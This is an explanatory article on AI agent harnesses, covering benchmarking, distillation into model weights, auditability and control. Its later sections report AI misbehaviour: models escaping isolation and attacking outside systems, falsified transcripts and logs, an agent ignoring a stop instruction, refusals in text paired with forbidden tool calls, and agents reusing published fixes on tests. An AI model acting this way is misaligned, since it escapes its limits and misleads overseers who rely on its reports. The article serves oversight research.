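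Another test within Harness-Bench supports this. Yao and colleagues chose the best harness for each model on some of the tasks, then tested those choices on the rest. Compared with using one harness for all the models, average scores, which include partial credit, changed by no more than 0.14 points, but the share of tasks completed in full rose by 2.5 to 2.7 points. Matching the harness to the model may therefore help an agent finish more of its tasks.

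Internet access can distort a comparison even more. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen agents looked up the published fix for the bug in 71% of their attempts, and 96% of those attempts passed. Liu and Han discarded these results and blocked access. Without such a block, a harness with better web search could appear better at programming.

### Disclosing the harness

Public leaderboards often rank models that ran in different harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), a position paper by Yunbei Zhang and colleagues that Liu and Han cite, calls for every comparison to name the harness used. This matters because the harness can change which model ranks higher. In Li and colleagues' results, Claude scored higher than GPT in OpenHands, but GPT led by a wide margin in Pi.

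A model's score in its own company's harness is not always its best. On Li and colleagues' three benchmarks, Claude Opus 5 scored highest in Claude Code on two, but GPT-6 Astra never scored highest in Codex.

Naming the harness is not enough either, because popular harnesses release more than two new versions a day and small details of the set-up can matter. OpenCode normally downloads its search program when an agent first needs it, and the download fails without internet access. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, OpenCode solved five fewer of the 45 hard tasks when Liu and Han did not install that program in advance. The difference could be chance, but a reader who knew only that the agent used OpenCode could not spot the problem. A useful report would also give the version, the adapter, the limits on time and output, and whether the agent had internet access.

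Even full disclosure does not show whether a difference is real. Liu and Han therefore recommend publishing a rerun of the same agent with every harness comparison and naming the model for which the result holds. This can require many runs. Wang and colleagues needed 8,025 to test five models in five harnesses on 107 tasks, with three repeats of each combination.

Zheng and colleagues offer a set of 80 tasks that costs about a quarter as much to run as their full 350 and was chosen to give similar results. On six combinations of model and harness that they had not used to choose the tasks, the scores were within 1.7 points of the full results. The smaller set is useful for catching a broken adapter or a serious mismatch, but a single run is too small to detect most of the differences that Liu and Han found between working harnesses.

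## Whether external abilities move back into the weights

If a model can learn what a harness supplies, the harness may be needed only until the next round of training. In Hu and colleagues' bug-fixing results, stronger Qwen models gained less from a fuller harness, which fits this idea but could be chance. Experiments in 2026 show that training can move reasoning habits and well-practised procedures into the weights. Training works less well for knowledge that depends on the situation, and a model trained in one harness often does much worse in another.

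### The argument that harnesses are temporary

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat systems built around human knowledge. In chess, for example, programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat programs built on expert knowledge of the game. Some developers apply this argument to agents. They reason that each harness feature should eventually become redundant, because harnesses contain a lot of hand-built structure and developers train new models on records of what harnesses produce. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, writes that models "keep absorbing the harness into their weights" and expects the harness to eventually manage people's attention instead.

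The history Sutton describes is a good reason to doubt hand-written instructions about how to think. But he recommends search and learning as general methods, and a harness that runs tests and tries again is also doing search. His argument also doesn't apply to information that did not exist during training, such as yesterday's conversation.

Developers train models on what harnesses produce. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) lists four public collections of training runs for coding agents, all recorded in the OpenHands harness.

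The evidence that features then become redundant is mixed. Prompting methods are the clearest examples of features that did. *Harness Engineering for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how early models needed solved examples in the prompt to give users what they wanted. OpenAI then trained InstructGPT on people's preferences, and people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Prompts such as "Let's think step by step" also lost much of their value once reinforcement learning taught models to write out their reasoning. Very detailed reasoning prompts can now make strong models perform worse.

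Developers have also removed parts of the software. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol dropped sessions in July 2026, so the model now has to carry identifiers from one call to the next. The same month, the newsletter *What do you build when the models keep changing?* (2026) reported that newer models had let the team behind a healthcare agent remove parts of its harness, but did not name them. Yet harnesses do not seem to be shrinking overall. Token use nearly doubled over the 35 releases that Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested.

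*Harness Engineering for LLM Agents* predicts that features that make up for a model's weaknesses, such as tracking the state of a task, will move into the weights. It predicts that permission checks and audit records will stay outside, because they are useful only if independent of the model. It also points out that people give stronger models longer and riskier tasks, which can create a need for new support even as old features disappear.

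### How training replaces a prompt

The simplest form of internalisation is prompt distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the output of a teacher model that has extra text in its prompt (*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, 2026). The student and the teacher can be copies of the same model. Suppose the extra text is an instruction to run the tests before opening a pull request. In one common version, training repeats these steps over many tasks:

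1. The student receives a task without the instruction and writes a reply.
2. The teacher receives the task with the instruction. At each point in the student's reply, it calculates how probable each possible next token is.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose the next step is either to run the tests or to open the pull request. The teacher gives these probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence is:

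0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.7) ≈ 0.79

As training reduces this number, the student becomes more likely to run the tests without being told to. The student writes the replies itself so that the teacher corrects the student's own mistakes.

### Distilling a whole harness

On-Policy Harness Self-Distillation, a method from May 2026, gives the teacher the results of a complete procedure instead of a fixed instruction. In *Training with Harnesses*, Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested it on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B with two harnesses.

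The first harness is for classification, such as choosing the criminal charge that fits a case. It retrieves five similar cases with known charges, and the model drafts an answer. It then retrieves five cases with the same charge as the draft and five with different charges, which the model uses to check the draft. The second harness is for mathematics. During training, the model receives a correct solution and turns it into a short plan, which then guides the full calculation.

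In both cases, the teacher is a frozen copy of the original model that receives the material the harness has gathered. The student receives only the question and learns to match the teacher's probabilities. After training, the student works without the harness.

The table compares the results with those of other training methods. The score for criminal charges is F1, which penalises both missing and wrong charges. The score for chemical reactions is the percentage correct, and the score for mathematics is the percentage of problems solved at least once in eight attempts.

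| Method | Criminal charges | Chemical reactions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.3 | 30.1 | – |
| Original model with harness | 60.2 | 79.0 | – |
| Reinforcement learning without the harness | 62.4 | 90.0 | 66.6 |
| Distillation from correct answers | 64.3 | 88.0 | 66.7 |
| Distillation from the harness | 69.5 | 90.8 | 69.5 |
| Distillation from the harness, with the harness put back | 68.4 | 83.6 | 69.1 |

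The original model's mathematics scores are missing because Zhao and colleagues measured them on single attempts. By that measure, the harness raised the model's average from 25.6% to 43.5%.

On both classification tasks, the distilled model did better without the harness than the original model did with it. But reinforcement learning did almost as well on chemical reactions, so most of that gain came from practising the task. The advantage was larger on criminal charges. In mathematics, the method was slightly worse than distillation from correct answers on two of the four tests. All the trained models' scores are somewhat inflated, because Zhao and colleagues reported each method's best test result from any point in training.

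Putting the harness back sometimes narrowed the model's reasoning. In one case, a man with heart disease died after a fight, and the correct charge was negligent homicide. Without the harness, the trained model gave both that charge and intentional injury in its answer. With the harness, all five retrieved cases involved intentional injury, and the model dropped the correct charge.

The model had learned to reason by comparing cases without learning the contents of the case collection. By the end of training, its reasoning cited a specific past case in 97.5% of the legal samples that Zhao and colleagues checked, although the prompt contained no cases. The model may have invented some of these, and there is no stored record to check them against.

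Zhao and colleagues conclude that training can internalise planning and self-checking, but not the results of a live web search or of running a program. They suggest testing the harness without the material that only training provides. If most of its benefit remains, the harness is a good candidate for distillation. Neither of their harnesses had an agent act over many steps, so the experiments do not show that a coding agent could work without its harness.

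### Reinforcement learning with skills and harnesses

In reinforcement learning inside a harness, the agent practises tasks with its usual tools and instructions. If a skill file is in the prompt throughout, the model can come to depend on it. Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL0*, therefore withdraw skills in stages. With *N* skill files and *S* stages, the largest number of files allowed in stage *s* is:

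*N* × (*S* − *s*) / (*S* − 1), rounded up

For the household tasks in ALFWorld, there are six files and three training stages, and the limit on the number of files falls from six in the first stage to three in the second and zero in the third. Every ten training steps, the program tests the model with and without each file and drops any that no longer help.

After this training, a model with three billion weights completed 87.9% of the household tasks without skills and 86.3% with them. When Lu and colleagues instead kept all the files in the prompt throughout training, the success rate fell by 12.3 points after they removed the files, so gradual withdrawal seems essential.

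Internalised skills did about as well as skills in the prompt. On household tasks, a larger model trained with SKILL0 scored 89.8%, while SkillRL, which keeps skills in the prompt, scored 89.9%. On questions that required searching, SkillRL scored 47.1% and SKILL0 44.4%, but SKILL0 needs less text. On the WebShop shopping tasks, removing the skills reduced the context from about 940 tokens per step to 490 without lowering accuracy. Lu and colleagues report a larger saving over SkillRL, but part of that comes from turning text into compressed images.

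Later methods are more selective about what they train on. *SIRI* (2026) trains the model on a skill-guided run only if the skill improved the result, then discards the skill library. *SKILLC* (2026) runs the same tasks with and without skills and rewards the model for succeeding without them. It reports gains of 5.5% on ALFWorld and 4.4% on WebShop over the strongest earlier method of this kind.

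These tests are favourable because the benchmarks repeat a few types of task. The sheet of rules that helped Chen and colleagues' agent win more household games required no model training, and a developer could change it in minutes.

A helpful harness can also be useful during training, even if the agent keeps it afterwards. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained some agents with a harness that explained the tools and listed the valid ones at each step. These agents scored up to 22.5 points higher than agents that trained with a sparse harness and got the same help only afterwards. The agents had to learn to use the help, so adding a good harness after training may not bring its full benefit.

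### Memories in the weights or in the context

*Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) is the most careful comparison for memories. It divided the experience of agents that operate phones into four kinds of item, then compared fetching the items into the prompt as notes with using them to train a small set of additional weights. The study covered three models and two phone environments, with three repetitions. The main environment had 1,106 test tasks per repetition.

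Wu and colleagues measured two properties of each item before training. Recurrence is how often the item comes up in other types of task in the same app. Dependence on the situation is 1 − *b*/*a*, where *a* is how often the item holds on screens nearly identical to the original and *b* is how often it holds on screens that are only similar. If an item holds 90% of the time on nearly identical screens and 45% on similar ones, its dependence is 1 − 0.45/0.90 = 0.5.

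| Kind of item | Example | Recurrence | Dependence on situation | Advantage of weights over notes, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locator | Where the search field is | 0.39 | 0.10 | +4.9 |
| Lesson | Which action worked after another failed | 0.45 | 0.53 | +1.5 |
| State fact | What must be true before a button works | 0.32 | 0.56 | −4.1 |
| Procedure | The order of steps for saving a city | 0.05 | 0.66 | −4.2 |

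For every kind of item, agents did better with the experience than without it, whether it was stored in the weights or as notes. Items that recur widely and hold in most situations did better in the weights, while procedures and facts tied to a situation did better as notes. The result for lessons was small and uncertain. A rule based on how widely an item recurs and how generally it holds correctly predicted the better place in all 24 combinations of item, model and environment, including for models it had not been fitted to. Storing each kind of item in its predicted place scored 3.5 points higher on average than storing everything in whichever single place was better for that model.

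The division is not permanent, since eight times as much training moved the balance for procedures 3.5 points towards the weights. Notes were much easier to share between models. One agent gained 3.6 points from reading procedures recorded by a different family of model, but lost 7.5 points when Wu and colleagues trained it on the same procedures.

*Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) found a much larger advantage for external memory in tests with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a cube. A model wrote a lesson after each attempt and stored it with a camera image. Models trained on runs guided by these lessons succeeded in 26 of 100 attempts when the training text included the gist of the lessons, and in 25 when it contained only the actions. Attaching the memory store to one of the trained models raised its successes from 15 to 49. The original model, without this training, reached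 48 with the same store.

The trained models corrected the arm's movement in much the same way every time, whereas the retrieved lessons led to a different correction for each position. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that knowledge tied to a situation works better as notes. Tu registered the main tests in advance but acknowledges that the training test was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. On a second, harder task, retrieval added only six points, which could be due to chance.

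A broader comparison, *Harness the Memory* (2026), tested 11 memory methods, including changes to the weights, and also found that none was best throughout. *Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (2026) proposes putting new facts into an external store and periodically training those that have proved stable into the weights.

### The cost of fitting a model to one harness

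Training on a harness's records can teach a model habits and formats specific to that harness. Thangarajah and colleagues tested open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified before and after others trained them for coding. The table shows pass rates for two of the trained models, both trained on OpenHands runs, and for the original models.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
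|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, trained from Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, trained from Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |

The Nebius model's score fell 29 points when it was moved from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent. Its original model also fell 11 points, so training accounts for perhaps 18 of the 29. SWE-Lego fell further in OpenCode, by 44 points, because OpenCode could not read the format of most of its tool calls. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because Thangarajah and colleagues took the trained models' OpenHands scores from other reports. Still, each trained model scored higher than its original in every harness, except SWE-Lego in OpenCode.

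Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that much of the problem lies in how a model learns to plan. They recorded 576 successful runs in Claude Code, each with a written plan, and trained another Qwen model on them. When tested without a separate planning step, the model's pass rate rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. The model kept its gains in a newer version of Claude Code, but most of them did not carry over to the other harnesses.

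A change that looks trivial to a person can disrupt a trained model. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) trained a model with two billion weights to operate simple web pages. Reversing the order of the fields in its input cut its success rate from 85.0% to 19.2%, although the fields' contents and the correct actions stayed the same.

They express an agent's performance as:

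performance = ceiling − mismatch

The ceiling is the best performance any model could achieve in the harness, and the mismatch is how far this model falls below it by choosing worse actions. Performance is the ceiling minus the mismatch, which was 0.438 − 0.015 = 0.423 with the original order and 0.438 − 0.484 = −0.046 with the reversed order. The ceiling was the same in both cases, so the whole drop came from the mismatch.

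Further training can reduce the mismatch. In another test, Mu and colleagues let the model make two clicks in one step. This raised the best performance the model could reach but at first lowered its success rate. After more training in the new harness, the model did better than one trained for as long in the old harness. A developer who compared the two harnesses without retraining would have chosen the old one.

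Similarly, a harness fitted to one model can work less well for others. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a harness built for one model lowered another's success rate on security tasks by 12.2 points. The same harness raised a third model's success rate by 24.5 points, but that model gained 32.2 points from a harness built for it.

### Deciding where knowledge should live

The experiments broadly support Zhou and colleagues' advice to store changing knowledge outside the model and stable, general abilities in the weights. Four questions help decide particular cases.

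**How often does it change?** A developer can correct a file at once, whereas changing the weights means more training and new tests.

Knowledge that many tasks need is a good candidate for moving into the weights. If several models need it, however, a file is easier to share.

*Learning to Remember* (2026) notes that external memory can be inspected, corrected and deleted directly. A developer cannot easily find and remove one fact among billions of weights. If information must be deletable, that requirement should usually outweigh any cost savings from moving it into the weights.

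**How much time, context and money does an external procedure use?** A procedure of 1,200 tokens sent with each of 40 calls uses 48,000 tokens per session. At an illustrative price of $0.10 per million tokens for text the provider has already processed, that costs $0.0048. If training and testing cost $500, training would pay for itself only after about 104,000 sessions, and the count would start again whenever the procedure changed. Training may be worth it sooner if the agent has to respond quickly or has little room in its context window.

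The table applies these questions to four examples.

| Example | Change | Reuse | Inspection or deletion | Best place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rate | When the law changes | Many users, in one country | People must be able to check it | Dated table or official service |
| Company's refund procedure | When the company changes its policy | Many cases, in one company | Staff must be able to read it | Skill file |
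| Grammar of a programming language | Slowly | Almost every coding step | Rarely necessary | Weights |
| User's address | When the user moves | One user | User may want it deleted | Memory store |

The weights can supply the general knowledge that a sale is taxable and that the agent should look up the tax rate. The table of rates needs dates because an invoice from last year may require last year's rate. An ordinary program should multiply the sale amount by the rate.

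The refund procedure depends on details such as the date of purchase and the condition of the product. In Wu and colleagues' tests, this kind of knowledge did better as notes. A company with millions of similar requests might still train a small model on the routine steps, but it should keep the refund limit in the harness, which can block any payment above it.

A model needs a programming language's grammar for every line of code it writes, so loading a manual each time would be slow and use a lot of context. A reference file is useful for a rare language or for features newer than the model's training data. The language's own tools can then catch many of the remaining errors.

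The user's address takes only a few tokens and matters only when the agent has to send something. Training it into a model that other people use would save almost nothing and could reveal the address to them.

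## Whether external structures make agents easier to audit

An operator can find a user's address in a memory store and delete it. Finding out why an agent sent a parcel to the wrong address is harder. Auditability is how far an outsider can establish, from records and external artefacts, what an agent did and why. It makes four demands:

- The record is complete.
- People can read it.
- It shows what actually drove the agent's behaviour.
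- Someone can check it at the volume the agent produces.

Moving knowledge out of the weights clearly makes it easier to read, but does much less to explain a particular action. Agents often ignore or misuse the text they receive, and people and models miss many faults in long logs. The biggest advantage of an external artefact is that an auditor can remove it and run the agent again.

### The argument from readable parts

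Zhou and colleagues hold that external structures are inspectable and make agents easier to govern. Their argument depends on three premises:

1. What an agent knows and the procedures it follows are in artefacts outside the model.
2. People can read those artefacts.
3. Reading them explains what the agent does.

If all three are true, people can explain an agent's behaviour without understanding its weights.

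In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued more broadly that an agent built from weaker models is safer than an equally capable larger model trained end to end. The weaker models carry out steps people understand and exchange results people can read. At each step the agent does what a person would approve of, so it doesn't need a measurable target that it could meet in unintended ways. He also thought that simpler models were less likely to hide their aims during training. Dividing a task into understandable parts makes it easier to tell what the whole system is doing and gives people more places to intervene. He acknowledged that the post was not a complete argument.

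Critics replied that future agents would not be easy to audit, because they expected developers to improve them mainly through more end-to-end training on complicated tasks. They also doubted that splitting tasks into readable sub-tasks improved results. Christiano answered that written reasoning and human-style tool use already improved models' performance, and he expected the advantage to grow.

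The critics were right about training, since developers now use reinforcement learning on agent tasks, which can move a harness's procedures into the weights. But agents in 2026 still act through tool calls that people can read, as Christiano expected. His comparison also requires a good harness to make up for a weaker model. Wang and Huang's Mingbird did this for very small models, but a year of work on Claude Code did little to improve a strong model's results on bug fixes.

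An agent's steps can be readable without being acceptable. Gertler and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation during internal security tests and compromised other organisations' systems. This behaviour contrasts with Christiano's claim that even the models of 2023 would avoid plans people found unacceptable, though the tests ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its products.

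### What artefacts and logs leave out

The model's weights still determine which artefacts an agent uses. A support agent's prompt may contain two prices and a rule to use the newer one, but the model has to apply the rule, and no file records how it does so. SkillsBench showed that the same skill file can help one model much more than another, so the file's text cannot fully explain what an agent does with it.

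Some artefacts are also unreadable. For example, an auditor can repeat a vector search and see the scores but still not know why a note about refunds scored higher than one about prices.

An auditor needs a log, a dated list of events, to find out which notes reached the model. A trace links the events of one run, including model calls, tool calls and their results. Platforms such as LangSmith, Langfuse and Arize Phoenix record and display traces, and the monitoring standard OpenTelemetry has emerging conventions for their format. According to *Annotrace* (2026), these platforms are not built for people to label each step in a structured way.

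A trace can omit what the model received, for instance when the harness has compacted a long history into a summary. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, warns that this makes the record opaque if the vendor does not disclose how the software produces the summary. The auditor would need the full history, the summary and the point at which the summary replaced the history.

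The record can also be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a web agent's log listed three items added to a restaurant order. The participant believed the log, but the basket contained only two items. According to Gertler and colleagues, an independent investigation of the July incident at OpenAI found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. A model's written reasoning can be unreliable in the same way.

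### Whether agents use what they are given

In *OpenSkillEval*, Ying, Ai and colleagues (2026) installed popular skills where agents could find them and asked for slides, posters, charts, reports and websites. In a sample of 100 tasks per agent, the agents opened the skill file about 48% of the time on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 opened it about 20% of the time. When the request told agents to use the skill, the average rose to 94%, but they still skipped some steps and contradicted others.

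Ignoring a skill isn't always a mistake. When told to use one, Claude opened it in over 95% of the presentation tasks but in fewer than half of the chart and report tasks. Ying and colleagues suggest that it reads a skill when it expects the skill to help. An auditor can easily see from the log that a skill file was never opened, but finding a skipped step requires comparing the whole run with the procedure.

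Many of a skill's rules may never come up in testing. *Skill Coverage* (2026) split skills into separate rules for what to do in particular circumstances, and found that the runs on a benchmark's leaderboard covered only 39% to 46% of them on average. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent would follow the rest.

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the content of memories makes a difference. The study covered four systems that learn from past runs, using 13 models and nine test environments. Some of the systems gave the model full records of earlier runs, short lessons drawn from them, or both. Zhao and colleagues emptied the records, shuffled their steps or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks, and damaged the lessons in similar ways.

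Damaging the full records usually lowered success sharply, while damaging the lessons usually had little effect on it. In one system that supplied only lessons, removing them lowered success, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols hardly did. An auditor who read the original lessons might have wrongly credited their advice for the agent's success. However, the experiments mostly measured success rates, so they could have missed lessons that changed how the agent worked but not whether it succeeded.

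The lessons, which the system writes from the agent's own runs, can also mislead it. Zhao and colleagues examined web tasks that agents completed without lessons but failed with them. Sometimes a lesson distracted the agent from the user's goal, which accounted for 62% to 79% of these failures with Qwen3-32B, depending on the website. In other cases, the agent relied on an outdated page layout or assumed something was true without checking.

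Even a log showing that an agent used a skill can give the wrong impression. Cho and Park (2026), in *Skill Following*, ran 17 models on programming and mathematics tasks, once with a tool for finding skills and once without it. For the tasks on which a model retrieved a skill, they calculated:

effect of skills = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

Here *b* is the number of tasks solved only with skills, *c* the number solved only without them, and *n* the number of tasks on which the model retrieved a skill. If 3 tasks out of 32 went from failure to success and 8 from success to failure, the effect would be (3 − 8) / 32, or −15.6 percentage points.

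Skills had a negative effect of that size on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's performance on one set of 80 programming tasks. Yet its pass rate was 6.2 points higher on tasks where it retrieved a skill than on tasks where it did not. It tended to look for skills on easier tasks, which made the skills appear helpful in the log. The effect was also negative on the three other sets of programming tasks, though some other models benefited from the skills they retrieved.

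### Finding faults in long records

People cannot read everything that agents produce. In *TRAIL* (2025), annotating one trace took a person 30 to 40 minutes. At 35 minutes each, annotating 10,000 runs a day would take about 5,800 hours, a full day's work for around 730 people. Checking a sample is more practical but can miss rare faults. If one run in 1,000 has a serious fault, a random sample of 100 has only a 9.5% chance of including one.

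Models can read far more than people, but they often pick the wrong step as the cause of a failure. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, collected 400 failed customer-service and similar runs and 86 failed coding runs. Three people labelled the critical error in each run, meaning the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have let the run succeed. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for the service runs and 0.67 for the coding runs, which were about four times as long.

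The best of seven models found the critical step in 52.5% of the service runs and 17.4% of the coding runs. A system that Qi and colleagues designed for this reached 52.8% and 24.4%. Naming a neighbouring step counted as a failure, so an answer marked wrong could still be useful. When agents retried failed tasks guided by the system's diagnoses, their success improved by an average of 10.8%.

Failed runs are hard to audit mainly because they contain many harmless mistakes. Qi and colleagues counted 381 errors in a sample of 50 failed runs, or 7.6 per run, but only one error in each run was critical. Agents later repaired 62% of the others.

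Automatic detectors can also look more reliable than they are. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) compared one detector with a person's judgment of whether an agent had really verified its work. Agreement was 0.29 on the same kind of scale. The person found no real verification in 75 of 81 traces, so a detector that always answered "no" would have been right 93% of the time.

People also miss faults. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of a web agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find a child's price and estimated one, and only three participants noticed.

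In the second study, participants judged finished answers. They recognised 39% of the incorrect answers as wrong when shown a flowchart of the agent's process, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so this comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. In the third study, a new display helped participants find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. Participants who missed an error were also more confident than with the old display.

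Test results seem to help reviewers more than records of runs do. Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regression-Test*, asked 18 software-engineering students whether edits to skills had broken anything. The students caught 57.3% of the harmful edits when given only the changed text, 68.0% when also given three records of runs, and 85.1% when given automatically generated tests and their results instead of the records. The median time per edit fell from 95 seconds with the text alone to 61 with the tests. The correct answers also came from running the edited skills, which may have favoured reviewers who had test results. The published rates of right and wrong judgments do not add up to 100%, so the exact figures are uncertain.

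### Tracing a wrong price

Suppose a company raises the price of its standard plan from €50 to €60, and a month later its support agent quotes a customer €50. The table shows four possible faults.

| Fault | What the log would show | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval fault | The search returned the old price note, and the new price never entered the prompt | Replace old notes or mark the current one |
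| Faulty procedure | The skill file told the agent to use last year's price list, and it did | Correct the file |
| Malformed call | The model put the plan's name where its number belonged, the price service rejected the call, and the model guessed | Clarify the tool description and block quotes without a successful lookup |
| Model error | The prompt contained only the right price, and the model wrote €50 | Have the harness compare each quote with the price list |

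Auditors can disagree about what caused a malformed call. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) found a trace in TRAIL in which an agent repeatedly sent unusable inputs to a tool for scrolling down a page. The annotators had attributed the error to the tool in two steps and to the model in the next two. *SearchAuditor* (2026) assigns the fault to the step that issued the wrong call or, if the call was right but the agent misread the result, to the first step that misread it. This rule makes labels consistent but doesn't settle what to repair, since a vague tool description may have caused the bad call.

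Now suppose the prompt contained both an old note with €50 and a reply from the price service with €60. The log alone cannot show whether the note caused the wrong quote. The auditor can test this with a replay:

1. Restore the same model, harness, memory store and customer request, and use the price service's recorded replies.
2. Run the agent ten times with the note.
3. Remove the note and run the agent ten more times, with nothing else changed.

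If the agent quotes €50 in nine runs with the note and one without it, the note is very probably a cause. Ten wrong quotes scattered at random over the 20 runs would split this unevenly only about 0.1% of the time. If the split were six to four, the auditor would need more runs, because chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 66% of the time.

Removing the note also shortens the prompt, so the auditor should try replacing it with an unrelated note of similar length. If two notes contain the old price, removing only one may change nothing, so the auditor has to remove both. The replay needs simulated versions of any tools that take payments or send messages, or it could charge the customer again.

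The note may not be the only cause, because the model also used it instead of the price service's reply. Running the same prompt with another model would show whether that model does the same.

Researchers have automated similar tests. *AgenTracer* (2025) uses a model to correct a failed run, one step at a time, to find the step that decided the outcome. It also plants errors in successful runs, so the location of the fault is known. Its analyser receives the right answer to each task, which an auditor may not have. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether each memory improves the agent's answer and rejects memories with harmful or unstable effects.

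### Recording which system acted

A replay with a different model or harness tests a different agent. The old price note might mislead one model but not its successor, and a new harness version might no longer retrieve it. A product name therefore doesn't fully identify the agent that acted. Gertler and colleagues argue that responsibility for an action must be attributed to a particular pairing of model and harness.

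In October 2026 they proposed a portable specification for recording that pairing in the same way across products. It requires the harness's name and exact version, the model used for each role, and entries for eight components:

- planning and control of the loop
- context and memory
- tools
- standing instructions and procedures
- the sandbox, which limits what the agent's code can reach
- permissions
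- checks and logs
- retries, time limits and saved progress

Separating standing instructions from memory would help explain the wrong price, because the agent can follow a correct procedure and still receive an outdated fact. The specification also separates what a company releases from what happens in each run. The table applies the specification's five records to the support agent.

| Record | Example |
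|---|---|
| What ships at release | Harness version, default model, tools and settings |
| What may change | Staff may edit skill files, but only an administrator may change permissions |
| Configuration at the start of the run | The company's own instructions and chosen model |
| Important changes during the run | A switch to a cheaper model, with who requested it, who authorised it and how long it lasted |
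| State at the end | Final settings, the quote and the saved files |

The specification does not require a record of every model output or tool call, so an auditor still needs a trace. According to Gertler and colleagues, Claude Code does not produce the last three records in this form, though an auditor could partly reconstruct the changes from its session logs and permission events.

An agent that can change its own harness could also leave the change out of the record. Gertler and colleagues therefore want run records kept in an append-only log that the agent cannot edit. Someone also has to compare the log with independent observations of the system, because secure storage does not guarantee that a logged action matches what the agent did.

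The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be documented and to log events automatically, but it does not prescribe a common record for harnesses. Companies may also resist disclosing their designs. Gertler and colleagues would let them keep source code and private prompts out of public records if authorised auditors could examine them. They expect pressure to come from leaderboards and large buyers, and Liu wants public procurement rules to cover harnesses too. The proposal includes no test of whether such records help auditors find more faults, and its eight components are based mainly on coding agents.

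Even a complete specification might not let the company reproduce the wrong quote. The specification describes how the memory store is set up, but adding a note may not count as a change to that set-up. The company would also have to save the store's contents as they were when the customer asked for the price.

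## Whether external structures make agents easier to control

Control is people's ability to set, enforce and reverse limits on what an agent does. External structures improve it a great deal when ordinary software enforces the limits and the agent cannot change that software. For example, a company that cannot work out why its agent wrongly quoted €50 can still prevent a repeat by having the harness block any quote that doesn't match the price list. But attackers can tamper with skills, memories and tool descriptions, and some agents have enough access to weaken their own limits. Rules based on the computing power used to train a model also largely fail to account for abilities added outside its weights.

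### Instructions and enforced limits

Suppose a support agent may refund up to €100 without approval. If the company writes this limit in a skill file, it holds only when the model reads and follows it. The company can instead put the limit in the payment program, which then rejects any larger refund whatever the model outputs.

Occasional lapses in following instructions matter more in longer jobs. If a model follows an instruction 99% of the time and the instruction applies 100 times in a run, the chance that the model never breaks it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In a report for the United Nations University, Liu applies the same calculation to ordinary errors. The calculation assumes that lapses are independent. If they tend to occur together, more runs will have none.

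An agent can also accept an instruction in words and then ignore it, whereas a stop button that ends the agent loop works whether or not the model complies. Liu describes an OpenClaw agent that kept deleting a security researcher's email after the researcher had told it to stop. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark that compared six leading models' text with their tool calls. Models sometimes refused a request in their text but made the forbidden call anyway, and the rate of such mismatches reached 79.3% in the worst condition.

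Instructions are still worth having. According to Gertler and colleagues, OpenAI developed a new test after its models broke out of their isolation in July 2026. In early results, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could be over 100 times lower with a finished product's harness and system prompt than in the research set-up. This result comes from a single test that changed the instructions and other things together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Even after a hundredfold reduction, some attempts would remain for an enforced limit to stop.

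### Permissions, isolation and approval

A permission check comes between the model's request and the action. Claude Code, for instance, has rules that allow a tool call, deny it or ask the user. For a refund, the harness compares the amount in the call with the limit. The check covers only the cases its author thought of. An agent could stay under a €100 limit and still refund the same customer €90 three times, so the company should limit the total as well.

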